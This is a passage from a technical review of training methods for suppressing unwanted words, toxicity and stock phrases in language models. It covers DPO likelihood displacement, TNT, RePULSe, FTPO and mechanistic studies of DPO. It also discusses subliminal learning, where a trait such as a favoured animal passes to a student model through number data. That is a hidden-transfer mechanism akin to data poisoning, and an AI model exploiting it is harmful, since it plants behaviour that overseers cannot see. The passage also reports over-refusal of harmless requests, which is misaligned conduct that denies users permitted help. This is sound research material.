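*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the transfer to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The size of the addition depends on a setting called the rank. Nief and colleagues found that the transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when training updated all the weights.

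The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. One model was trained, under its default system prompt, on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. It then named the wolf as its favourite animal in up to 50% of answers with that prompt, but in at most 13% with an empty one, compared with 9% before training. The unembedding matrix is the same whatever the prompt, so overlap between its rows can't be the whole explanation.

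*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) tested the link without any training. Velmurugan instructed a model to love a certain number, then measured how likely it was to name each of 18 animals as its favourite. The average correlation between this likelihood and the similarity of the animal's row to the number's row was 0.188 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.108 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Even the higher figure accounts for less than 4% of the variation. Because the weights never changed, the result is evidence about entanglement between tokens but not about how traits transfer in training.

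Madl's main result still stands despite these objections. All of the students' weights were trainable, so the result is not a LoRA artefact, and interventions on the rows removed the effect. The evidence that tokens with related meanings move together is therefore good, but the evidence for hidden links between an animal and a number is much weaker. Suppressing a slur will probably have its largest side effects on similar words.

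### From one prefix to another

Because predictions share most of the network's weights, a step that targets a word after one prefix, x, also changes predictions after another prefix, x′. For a small step, the change in the log-probabilities after x′ is approximately

Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x).

The three factors, which Ren calls the AKG decomposition, work from right to left:

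- **G(x)** is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits after x. When the aim is to lower log p_w, it is 1 − p_w for w and −p_j for every other token, as in the four-token example.
- **K(x′, x)** measures how strongly the shared weights link the two predictions. It multiplies the derivatives of the logits after x′, taken with respect to every weight, by the same derivatives after x. If the two sets of logits depend on the weights in unrelated ways, K is close to zero and the step has little effect after x′.
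- **A(x′)** subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the probabilities after x′, from each individual change. This turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities.

If training updates only the last layer, K becomes a single number, the inner product of the two hidden vectors. Suppose that the inner product of x′ with x is half that of x with itself. In the four-token example, the logits after x′ then change by −0.475, +0.30, +0.15 and +0.025, half as much as those after x. These changes depend on which tokens were likely after x, so the most likely word in a quarrel can gain probability in a recipe, even if it makes no sense there.

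A developer could try to protect the other tokens by changing only the unwanted word's row. Their odds relative to one another would then stay the same after every prefix. But the change would lower the unwanted word's logit after any prefix whose hidden vector had a positive inner product with that of the training prefix, and most such products seem to be positive. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that over 99% of the inner products between hidden vectors from different responses were positive in Llama-3-8B, on a standard preference dataset. As with deleting the token everywhere, the change would make the word less likely in "William the Bastard" as well as in insults.

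The link between prefixes also makes training useful. A model that learned to avoid an insult only after the exact prefixes in its training data would be as likely as before to use it in a new quarrel. A developer needs K to be large between two quarrels and small between a quarrel and a recipe. The network's existing representations largely determine whether K has these values.

A training step that teaches a model to refuse a question about killing a person is likely to raise the probability of refusing a question about killing a stuck computer process, if the network represents the two questions similarly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the decomposition to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. It approximates K and follows only the first token of each response to keep the calculation manageable.

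Ren found traces of the same sharing in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. As a model trained on question-answer pairs, its probability for a rephrased version of the right answer rose at first, then fell as probability shifted to the exact wording. Its probability for the answer to a different training question kept rising throughout, although that answer did not fit the question asked. Ren suggests that this may contribute to hallucination, because the model reuses a phrase from one context in another where it is false.

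The formula covers a single small step, and K changes as the network learns. Over a dataset of thousands of pairs, the rejected responses may together noticeably change the model's output on an unrelated prompt, even if the effect of each one is negligible.

### When the preferred response also loses

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Suppose the probability of the preferred response falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and that of the rejected one from 0.3 to 0.01. The ratio between them rises from 2 to 20, so the loss falls, but other responses now have 0.79 of the probability. Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred response becomes less probable while the loss falls. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

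Earlier researchers had noticed that the preferred answer's probability could fall during training, and blamed complications such as long responses or large datasets. Razin and colleagues reproduced the fall with one-token answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that gained included "No" and "Never".

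Their explanation starts from the unembedding matrix. To widen the gap between the two answers, a step moves the hidden vector along W₊ − W₋, the preferred token's row minus the rejected token's row. Any other token gains or loses according to how well its own row lines up with that difference. The preferred token does worse the larger this quantity is:

W₊ · W₋ + Σ π(z) · W_z · (W₊ − W₋),

where the sum runs over all the other tokens z and π(z) is the probability of each.

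A case with one-number rows shows how "Yes" can win. Let the row be −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". Then W₊ − W₋ is −1 − (−2), or +1, so the hidden vector rises by 1. The logits change by −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". The model now favours "No" over "Never" more strongly, as the training asked, but "Yes" has gained on both. (Training also changes the rows themselves, which helps the preferred token and may or may not be enough to save it.)

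For longer responses, the hidden vectors at each position matter too. Let H₊ be the sum of the hidden vectors over all positions of the preferred response, and H₋ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, as

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊.

A higher CHES score means the network represents the two responses more similarly, and the theory predicts more displacement. The derivation assumes each hidden vector can move freely, which is not true in a real network, so the prediction needed testing. The researchers split preference data by score into groups of 512 pairs and trained a model on each group. Ranking the groups by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. With low-scoring pairs, the preferred responses gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other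 did not predict displacement.

### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two responses from each model for every request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts. They used an automatic judge to label each response as a refusal or not, and marked refusals as preferred. When both or neither were refusals, they used a reward model to choose the preferred response. They then trained each model on its preference data with DPO.

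On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The training had no other goal, such as helpfulness, that could have made the models more likely to answer.

The likely cause is that the models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training then made one refusal less likely in favour of another that the network represented in much the same way. As with "No" and "Never", both could lose probability, which went to responses that complied.

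Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores solved the problem, and refusal rates rose as intended. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Adding a supervised term that directly rewards the preferred response also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did. A separate dataset with more varied responses and human labels caused no displacement.

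DPO does not usually make models less safe, and Razin and colleagues note that its success on general benchmarks suggests displacement is often benign. But a developer might easily create pairs like the ones that went wrong, for example by pairing each sentence that contains a rude word with a clean version of the same sentence. Whether this would cause displacement depends on how the network represents the two sentences. The number of edits between them predicts this poorly, so the developer would have to compute the score.

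These experiments date from 2024, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. Ren describes later experiments, run with Wenlong Deng and others, in which a milder form of the effect appeared in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Correct answers sometimes gained little probability, or lost some, after an update meant to favour them. The researchers sampled eight answers to each of 40 mathematics questions and compared a normal update with one that ignored the wrong answers. For most questions, the correct answers gained more probability when the update ignored the wrong ones.

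Penalising the wrong answers did damage because they contained correct steps. One of them listed the prime numbers below 30 correctly and went wrong only at the end, but GRPO penalised every token in it, including those that also appeared in correct answers. Discarding all the wrong answers could hurt performance, since the model also learns from them. Deng, Ren and colleagues instead weakened the penalty on tokens that closely resembled those in correct answers, and average scores on mathematics benchmarks rose.

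## Training experiments that suppress chosen words or toxic text

Training losses for unwanted tokens have existed since at least 2020, but the early ones lowered a token's probability without controlling which other tokens gained that probability. Zhang and colleagues describe two of these losses. Negative likelihood, from He and Glass (2020), reverses ordinary training by lowering log p_w for an unwanted token w. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced the same year to reduce repetition, raises log(1 − p_w). Margaret Li and colleagues then applied unlikelihood training to problems in dialogue, such as contradictions.

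The two losses have very different effects on rare tokens. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that the unlikelihood gradient is the negative-likelihood gradient multiplied by p_w / (1 − p_w). This factor is 9 for a token with probability 0.9 and about 0.001 for a token with probability 0.001. Unlikelihood training therefore acts strongly on likely words and hardly at all on rare ones. This avoids most of the squeezing caused by pushing down rare words, but leaves those words nearly as likely as before.

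Zhang and colleagues found that neither loss works alone, because training only on negative examples made the model's output entirely disfluent after a few steps. The original methods also trained the model toward a correct token at the same position, but a developer who has only bad outputs doesn't know the correct token. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined each loss with ordinary likelihood training on the unflagged tokens.

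The models still developed odd faults. Negative likelihood caused the jump in word repetitions described earlier, in summaries such as "Aer Lingus is to stop flying to the the the the". (For one of the two tasks, writing replies to online comments, the paper's text reports a 38-fold rise, but the counts in its results table give an 18-fold rise.) Unlikelihood training caused fewer repetitions but put stray question marks in about 5% of replies. One reply changed from the original model's "I'm not a troll" to "I'm not a ?? inbot".

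### Targeted Negative Training

Zhang and colleagues designed Targeted Negative Training (TNT) to control how a model redistributes the probability taken from unwanted output. They define the minimal targeted update as the distribution that excludes unwanted output and has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. This is the reference model's distribution conditioned on excluding that output.

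Their loss, however, trains the model to imitate masking. The original model writes an output for each training input, and an annotator flags the unwanted tokens. At every position, the loss measures the distance between the current model's next-token distribution and a target distribution. The target is the original model's distribution, except that where a token is flagged, that token is removed and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

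Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that matches all these targets also matches the minimal targeted update. But masking and conditioning usually give different results, so a perfectly trained model would still produce "what a load of" as often as before and change only the next word. They mention that TNT could possibly get closer to conditioning by building its targets with a 2022 method from Meng and colleagues, which estimates, for each prefix, the chance that the finished text will satisfy a rule.

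Working token by token lets the software compute each distance exactly, over the whole vocabulary. A generated text is only one sample from the distribution over whole texts, but one pass through the network over that text gives the complete next-token distribution after every prefix.

A little algebra shows how TNT differs from unlikelihood training. Let t be the target at a flagged position, p the current model's distribution, and p̃ the same distribution with the flagged token removed and the rest rescaled. Then

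KL(t ‖ p) = −ln(1 − p_w) + KL(t ‖ p̃).

The first term is the unlikelihood loss. The second is zero only if the other tokens keep their original relative odds, so it penalises any loss of locality within the prediction. In the earlier four-token example, the gradient step left the unwanted word with a probability of 0.012 but inflated the probability of the most likely token. Unlikelihood training would give that result a loss of 0.012, and TNT would add 0.014 for the distorted odds.

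The second term has no gradient while the model is still identical to the original, so the first step is the same as in unlikelihood training and distorts the odds among the other tokens. Later steps can undo this distortion because it then adds to the loss.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the KL divergence in the other direction, KL(p ‖ t), which heavily penalises any probability left on a flagged token because the target there is almost zero. They add a millionth to every entry of the target to keep the divergence finite. In general, the versions that use this direction for flagged tokens could remove more of the unwanted behaviour, while the version that uses KL(t ‖ p) throughout changed the model least.

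### How much of the output survived

The main tests used T5-base, a model with 220 million parameters. For the toxicity test, Zhang and colleagues trained it to reply to online comments. A separate classifier flagged toxic words in 8.2% of its replies. The researchers had discarded many clean training examples to raise the share with obscene words from about 2% to 10%.

They then updated the model with each method and compared its new replies to its old ones on the same test inputs. The table shows versions that cut toxicity by at least 75%. BLEU measures the overlap in short sequences of words on a scale from 0 to 100.

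| Loss on flagged tokens | Loss on other tokens | Toxic replies | BLEU | Identical replies | Repeated words | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 8.2% | 100 | 100% | 16 | 4 |
| Negative likelihood | Likelihood | 1.8% | 13.6 | 2% | 287 | 136 |
| Unlikelihood | Likelihood | 1.7% | 37.1 | 20% | 23 | 1,122 |
| TNT, KL(t ‖ p) | Likelihood | 1.8% | 33.8 | 18% | 36 | 1 |
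| TNT, KL(t ‖ p) | KL(t ‖ p) | 1.9% | 61.1 | 40% | 33 | 3 |
| TNT, KL(p ‖ t) | KL(t ‖ p) | 1.0% | 60.2 | 40% | 21 | 3 |

TNT did much better than the older losses, and the table helps to explain why. Replacing unlikelihood with the TNT loss on flagged tokens alone almost eliminated the stray question marks but did not make the replies more like the originals. The gain in similarity came from changing the loss on the other tokens. Likelihood training pushes each token in the sample towards a probability of 1, which changes the predictions even where nothing was wrong, whereas the KL term penalises changes to the whole distribution.

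Even the best version was far from local, though, because it changed at least 56% of the clean replies. The software always chose the most likely token, and the TNT target for a clean reply is the original distribution at every position. A model that matched its targets perfectly would therefore have reproduced every clean reply word for word. About 92% of all replies were clean, but the best version reproduced 40% of the total.

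This method of generation exaggerates small changes, since a tiny shift can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens and change the rest of the reply. An exact-match score can't distinguish such replies from ones that reflect a real change in the model. Training a control model in the same way on the same replies, but with no tokens flagged, would show how much rewording comes from further training of any kind.

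The second test targeted hallucinations in news summaries, using an automatic check for names and other entities that did not appear in the article. About 21% of the original summaries contained one. When hallucinations were cut by at least 75%, the best TNT version had a BLEU score of 49.2, slightly below the 50.3 for unlikelihood training, and only 7% of its summaries were identical to the originals. TNT did introduce fewer stray question marks, 67 against 324. Its advantage in similarity appeared at smaller reductions, where it reached BLEU scores that the older losses didn't reach at any setting.

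Hallucinations may be harder to remove without changing the rest of the text because they were more common and names are central to a news summary. Fine-tuning on data without hallucinations, a common alternative, did worse, lowering the hallucination rate only to 13.6% and leaving 7% of the summaries unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the summary test with a one-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM 2. TNT kept more of the original text for reductions of up to 50%. For larger reductions, the older losses kept more of the text but caused many more obvious disfluencies.

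When Zhang and colleagues trained on human-written comments instead of the model's own replies, all the methods changed the model more for the same drop in toxicity. The model's own replies contain the prefixes most likely to recur in use, so training on them protects the predictions that follow those prefixes but not predictions after other prefixes.

The toxicity figures are less reliable because the same classifier flagged the training examples and judged the results. It was only moderately accurate, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of about 66 out of 100 on its test set. Some of the measured drop may therefore come from the model switching to insults that the classifier doesn't recognise. Masking makes this more likely because it raises the probability of every unflagged token by the same factor, including other insults. Zhang and colleagues warn of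 this and suggest further rounds of flagging. The order of the rounds doesn't affect the target distribution, since removing two tokens and rescaling gives the same result whichever is removed first.

TNT also can't flag a bad output that never appears in its sample of generated text. One method from 2025 deals with outputs too rare for ordinary sampling to find, and another from the same year deals with words the model strongly prefers.

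### Why reinforcement learning stalls on rare words

Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it during training, which happens less often as training succeeds. Zhao and colleagues argue that the remaining probability matters because a model that answers billions of queries will make a one-in-a-million mistake thousands of times.

In the single-token case, the average step is proportional to the unwanted word's probability, p_w, so each halving of p_w takes more steps than the last. Halving it from 1 in 100,000 takes about a hundred times as many steps as halving it from 1 in 1,000. If every step instead included an example of the unwanted word, each halving would take about the same number of steps.

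Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, supplies those examples. It trains a second language model, which can start as a copy of the first, to produce low-reward outputs. The aim is to sample from the distribution

σ(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(−k · r(y)),

where p is the model in training, r is the reward and k sets how strongly to favour bad outputs. This distribution favours outputs that are both bad and still fairly likely. The second model only approximates σ, so the software gives each sample a weight to correct for the mismatch. The main model then takes a combined step that raises its average reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and lowers the log-probability of the bad samples.

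In an earlier version of this second part, Zhao and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the bad samples, comparing each one's reward with the group average. Since the whole group was bad, training raised the probability of outputs that were less bad than average, and the model soon learned to write them. Lowering the log-probability of every sample avoids this problem.

The first test of RePULSe used DistilGPT2, a very small model, with a single prompt, "This man is a", and at most two tokens of output. The reward came from a toxicity classifier. An output counted as bad if it contained any token from a hand-picked list, mostly swear words.

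With only two tokens, they could calculate the probability of a bad output exactly. It is the total probability of a listed first token, plus the probability of each clean first token times the chance that a listed token follows it:

P(bad) = Σ_{listed a} P(a) + Σ_{clean a} P(a) · P(listed token | a).

The second sum requires a prediction after each of roughly 50,000 possible first tokens, which is feasible for two tokens but not for a paragraph. An exact calculation matters because the final probabilities are so low that a random sample might contain no bad outputs.

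Two standard reinforcement learning methods quickly lowered the probability but then reduced it little further. RePULSe kept lowering it throughout training and ended far below them, with almost the same average reward. To account for RePULSe's extra model, every method got the same number of samples, so RePULSe made only half as many updates to the main model.

### What equal reward leaves out

The almost equal average rewards show that RePULSe didn't make the outputs noticeably worse by the classifier's standard, but the probabilities of unrelated words could still have changed. Suppose "doctor" and "teacher" have the same reward and each has probability 0.3. If training moves them to 0.59 and 0.01, the model will rarely write "teacher", but the average reward won't change.

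The test also compares the trained models with each other, not with the model before training. Its main version had no KL penalty, so every method could shift probability among clean words to score slightly higher, and all of them could have drifted equally far from the original model.

RePULSe may cause drift because its extra loss lowers the log-probability of outputs that are often already rare, which is when squeezing is worst. Zhao and colleagues chose this loss over unlikelihood because unlikelihood has little effect on rare tokens. The loss's stronger effect on rare words lets RePULSe keep making progress, but it may also shift probability to whichever clean words are already most likely. The ordinary reward term could partly offset this shift, but only if it scores those words differently.

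The exact calculation could answer the question for this prompt, because it already produces the next-token distribution after "This man is a" and after every clean first token. Comparing these with the original distributions would show whether "doctor" and "teacher" had kept their odds.

### RePULSe with a KL penalty

Zhao and colleagues' two larger tests included a KL penalty. One trained SmolLM-135M-Instruct with responses of up to 20 tokens, and the other trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with responses of up to 100. Both used 20,000 prompts, a mix of ordinary requests and prompts designed to provoke bad output. Separate reward models scored the responses. A response counted as bad if it scored below −5 in the SmolLM test, where scores ran from about −7 to 7, or below −7 in the Llama test, where they ran from about −10 to 10.

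The researchers plotted the share of bad responses to new prompts against the average return, which is the reward minus the KL penalty. RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between the two than the standard methods in the larger test. In the smaller test, it did so where bad responses were already rare. Models trained with RePULSe also seemed somewhat more robust to adversarial prompts.

Average return is better evidence than average reward about the rest of the distribution. For a given prompt and penalty, a higher return means the model is closer, in KL divergence, to the ideal update p*. Two methods with the same return are equally far from p*, though they may differ from it in different ways.

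But p* is not a local update here, because the reward models also score some clean responses higher than others. A one-point difference in score multiplies the odds between two clean responses by about 148 in the smaller test (β = 0.2) and by only 1.65 in the larger one (β = 2). A high return therefore shows that training came close to an objective that included changing harmless text.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the strong KL penalties in these tests also favoured RePULSe, because training got close to its end point quickly and halving the number of updates made little difference. With weaker penalties, RePULSe did much worse than standard methods that had used all their updates. It may also work poorly on a model that already produces few bad outputs, since the second model then has little to learn from. The second model is also a risk, because it is trained to produce harmful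 text and someone could steal or misuse it.

### Suppressing a model's favourite phrases

The third method targets overused words. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) studies "slop", the stock phrases that make text recognisable as machine-written. In 2,000 stories by Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, the name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as frequent as in human writing. These phrases are harmless, but they are a demanding test of whether training can suppress a word without changing the rest of the output. Suppressing a slur may need only a small change in most contexts, whereas "Elara" may be the model's most likely name for a heroine, so removing it means shifting a lot of probability to other words.

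A simple token ban works badly because banning "catatonic" by its first token, "cat", also bans every other word that starts with that token. The Antislop sampler instead lets a complete banned phrase appear, then goes back to its first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. It leaves the text before the phrase unchanged, so it is closer to masking than to conditioning, though it masks whole phrases instead of single tokens.

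The ban can be soft, which allows a banned word when the alternatives are much less likely. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" has probability 0.99 while the next best word has 0.0005. A moderate setting lowers "tapestry" to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times as likely as the alternative. The sampler excludes candidates far less likely than the best one, so it still chooses "tapestry". The main drawback is that the sampler produced text 69% more slowly with 1,000 banned patterns and 96% more slowly with 8,000.

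Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) trains the suppression into the weights instead. Each time the sampler goes back, it records the text so far, the rejected token and several plausible alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the rejected token might be "Elara" and the chosen ones "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". The training loss has three parts:

- **A preference term** raises each chosen token's logit relative to the rejected token's. It fades out as the gap approaches a set margin, so tokens that are already winning get no further push.
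- **A loose tether** penalises the squared change in the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens, but only once a logit has moved more than a set distance.
- **A tight tether** penalises any squared change in the logits of all the other tokens.

### Why the tether acts on logits

A KL penalty intended to keep the other tokens in place also penalizes the probability changes that are unavoidable when a dominant token becomes less likely. Suppose "Elara" has probability 0.90, "Nadia" has 0.06 and an untargeted name has 0.04. Lowering Elara's logit by 4 and leaving the others fixed gives probabilities of about 0.14, 0.52 and 0.34. The untargeted name is now more than eight times as likely, although its logit and its odds relative to "Nadia" haven't changed.

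The KL penalty counts this rise as drift, and its gradient would push the untargeted name's logit down. The squared-error penalty on that logit is zero. Paech and colleagues chose it for this reason. It fits locality within a prediction well, because fixed logits mean fixed relative odds. (It is slightly stricter than necessary, since it also penalises a harmless shift common to all the logits.)

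FTPO is designed to promote the chosen tokens as well as suppress the rejected ones, so it isn't a minimal update even in principle. In one run with the default settings, the chosen tokens' logits rose by 1.23 on average, the rejected tokens' fell by 3.93 and the other tokens' fell by 0.26. Taken at face value, these averages mean that the odds of a rejected token against an untargeted one fell to about a fortieth of their original value. They also mean that the odds of a chosen token against an untargeted one rose more than fourfold, which wouldn't have happened if the update had only removed "Elara".

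Average logit changes can also hide severe damage to a model's output. When Paech and colleagues effectively switched off the margin, the model collapsed into repeating single words, and its writing score fell from 67.8 to 19.6 out of 100. Yet the other tokens' logits changed by an average of −0.35, close to the −0.26 in the healthy run. This average covers tens of thousands of tokens, so it barely reflects changes to the few that are likely to be chosen, and changes in opposite directions cancel out. The difference between the runs was clearer in the rejected tokens' logits, which fell by 7.02, nearly twice as far as in the healthy run.

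### FTPO against DPO and token bans

Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with DPO on the same pairs. They trained Gemma-3-12B to avoid lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns, then scored 1,000 new stories for each version. In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Gemma-3-12B | Listed patterns removed | Writing quality | Lexical diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
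|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 100 | 0.590 | 0.888 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 | 0.559 | 0.876 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 98 | 0.565 | 0.880 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 | 0.592 | 0.889 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 | 0.541 | 0.847 |
| DPO, 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 82 | 0.549 | 0.861 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 | 0.571 | 0.864 |

FTPO removed more of the listed patterns than DPO and did less damage on every measure. Token banning was worse than either, and its writing score fell to 28 with 8,000 patterns. The gap between FTPO and DPO was widest in stories of about 30,000 tokens, where the original model scored 51.3, the FTPO versions scored between 47.5 and 52.3, and the DPO versions scored between 26.9 and 36.6. Small faults have more chances to compound in a long story, and repetition in particular tends to cause more repetition.

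As a side effect, FTPO with the 2,000-pattern list lowered the MMLU score by 3.1 percentage points, or about 5% of its original value, even though the training data consisted of stories. This is somewhat more than the "1-3%" in the paper's text. Oddly, the longest list caused no drop. DPO shows the same pattern, with its largest loss for the shortest list, which suggests a cause in the training data or schedule that both methods shared.

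The comparison depends partly on β, which controls how closely DPO keeps the model to the reference model. The table uses a β of 0.1. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, Paech and colleagues raised β to 1.0, and DPO's loss in writing quality fell below 1%. FTPO still did better, removing 94% of the listed patterns against DPO's 75%. Raising β preserves quality but weakens suppression, so the large quality losses in the table aren't inherent to DPO.

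These pairs should have suited DPO well, because both answers are single tokens after the same prefix, and in that case DPO's gradients on the other logits cancel. The damage therefore probably comes from the shared hidden vectors and weights. FTPO limits it by stopping the preference updates early and directly penalising changes to the other logits.

Both methods also benefited from a limit on which weights could change. Paech and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on only the last five layers and the output layer and froze the rest, which left most of the network's internal processing unchanged. Every trained version in the main comparison used this freezing, so the comparison doesn't show how much of FTPO's good result depends on it.

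The restriction doesn't guarantee that changes stay within particular contexts, because the output layer contributes to the prediction after every prefix. Llama-3.3-70B was prone to repetition and other faults during this kind of training, so the researchers restricted training further, to the output layer alone. FTPO then removed 66% of the patterns on a 1,000-item list, with little change in the benchmark scores. For Mistral-Small, the figure was 89%.

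### Who judged the writing, and what replaced "Elara"

GPT-5 scored the short stories for spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the long ones. This rubric works well for detecting a broken model but poorly for detecting a change in style, because the models score each story separately and a different story can be just as good. Paech and colleagues call for human raters to repeat the comparison.

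Scoring stories one at a time also misses cases where one cliché replaces another. If every princess called Elara became Isolde, each story would read well, and the suppression score would be perfect because it counts only the listed patterns. The researchers' software can address this by finding phrases that became overused under the first ban and adding them to the list. But the published settings for the 2,000-pattern run set the quotas for these additions to zero, so the list did not change.

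Some indirect evidence suggests that new overused words did not replace the suppressed ones wholesale. Lexical diversity stayed between 95% and 101% of its original level under FTPO, so the model's vocabulary did not shrink much. Paech and colleagues also listed the most overused words and phrases in the new model's stories and compared the list with those for other models and for human authors. The FTPO version was closer to the human authors than any other model they tested. Neither result rules out a new overused name, which would barely affect diversity and would be one entry on a list of 200. Ranking words by how much their frequency rose after training would check for this directly.

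Another Antislop test checked whether models could still use a banned phrase on request, by instructing them to write a story that used it exactly three times. At a medium setting, the Antislop sampler removed about 90% of banned phrases in ordinary stories but allowed them fully when the prompt requested them. Any method for suppressing slurs would need to pass a similar test, such as keeping "William the Bastard" in a history essay.

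### Which kind of locality each experiment tested

The TNT and FTPO losses are both designed to limit changes to other tokens in the same prediction. Only the FTPO experiments report what happened to the other tokens' logits, which barely moved on average, even in the run that collapsed. The evidence for TNT is indirect. Its outputs contained almost no stray question marks, which suggests that the probability removed from unwanted words went to sensible ones.

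The experiments provide less evidence on whether suppression changes responses to unrelated prompts. Each TNT model had a single task, so its tests included no unrelated prompts. RePULSe's larger tests used both ordinary and provocative prompts but averaged the results together, which could hide a change in responses to the ordinary ones. FTPO's knowledge and mathematics tests come closest because they are unrelated to storytelling, but they record only whether answers are correct. A model can keep its score while changing the wording of every answer.

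The best evidence on whether training leaves the rest of a model's output unchanged is TNT's count of replies that stayed identical, and it is discouraging. That test looks only at the reply produced by choosing the most likely token at each step, so it can't show whether training preserved the relative probabilities of different clean replies.

The researchers could test this directly with little compute by sampling several clean responses to each prompt from the original model and computing each response's log-probability before and after training. If the update is local over whole outputs, the log-probabilities of all clean responses to a given prompt change by the same amount. Any spread in those changes measures how far the update departs from conditioning.

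## What changes inside the network when toxicity falls

Researchers can also compare a model's weights and internal activity before and after training. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai et al., 2024) reports an early detailed case, in which DPO cut the toxicity score of GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, by more than half. Yet the model's weights barely changed, and the parts of the network that promote toxic words remained.

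### Toxic directions in GPT-2

The hidden vector, from which the network computes its logits, builds up layer by layer. Each of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has 4,096 neurons. Neuron i has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. If x is the hidden vector that enters the MLP, the MLP adds

Σ σ(x · kᵢ) · vᵢ

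to it, where σ is a fixed function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and grows with positive ones. The number σ(x · kᵢ) is the neuron's activation. The key determines when the neuron is active, and the value vector determines what it adds. If a value vector points in a similar direction to a word's row in the unembedding matrix, the neuron raises that word's logit whenever its activation is positive.

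To find toxic value vectors, Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe, a classifier that measures how far the hidden vector points in one learned direction. They used about 560,000 labelled comments, and the probe correctly classified 94% of those held out from training. They then selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Several of these promote curse words, and one promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

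A probe can find a direction that only correlates with toxic text, so Lee and colleagues tested whether these vectors affect the output. They gave the model 1,199 prompts known to elicit extremely toxic text and subtracted one vector at a time from the last layer's hidden vector. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, and subtracting a single value vector lowered it to 0.305.

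### What DPO changed

For the DPO training, Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's normal output, and the rejected one came from GPT-2 with its activations pushed in the toxic direction. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs, and the toxicity score fell to 0.208.

Every parameter in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, but two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.99 still differ by 14% of that length. Training left the toxic value vectors essentially unchanged but made their neurons less active. Small weight changes across many layers together moved the hidden vector away from the regions that activate those neurons.

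Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text instead of removing it. They confirmed that the ability was still there by restoring the toxic behaviour with a simple intervention.

The paper also lists the five most likely next words for three prompts, and more than the curse words changed. After "So I'm starting to think she's full of", training replaced "something" with "surprises" in the top five, so two harmless words changed order. After "You are such a piece of", "art" and "cake" overtook "garbage", which a developer might welcome. Three selected prompts can't show how common such changes are.

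The model also became slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Its perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average negative log-probability per token, rose from 21.7 to 23.3. A local update would have left perplexity almost unchanged, because Wikipedia contains few toxic words. But the training prompts also came from Wikipedia, so this result is weak evidence about contexts far from the training data.

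### Toxic neurons explain little of the drop

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether less active toxic neurons could account for DPO's effect. They trained four models on the same pairs, then used activation patching, which meant running each original model with selected neurons set to their average activations in the DPO-trained version. If DPO worked mainly by making toxic neurons less active, patching those neurons alone should reproduce most of the drop in toxicity.

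| Toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
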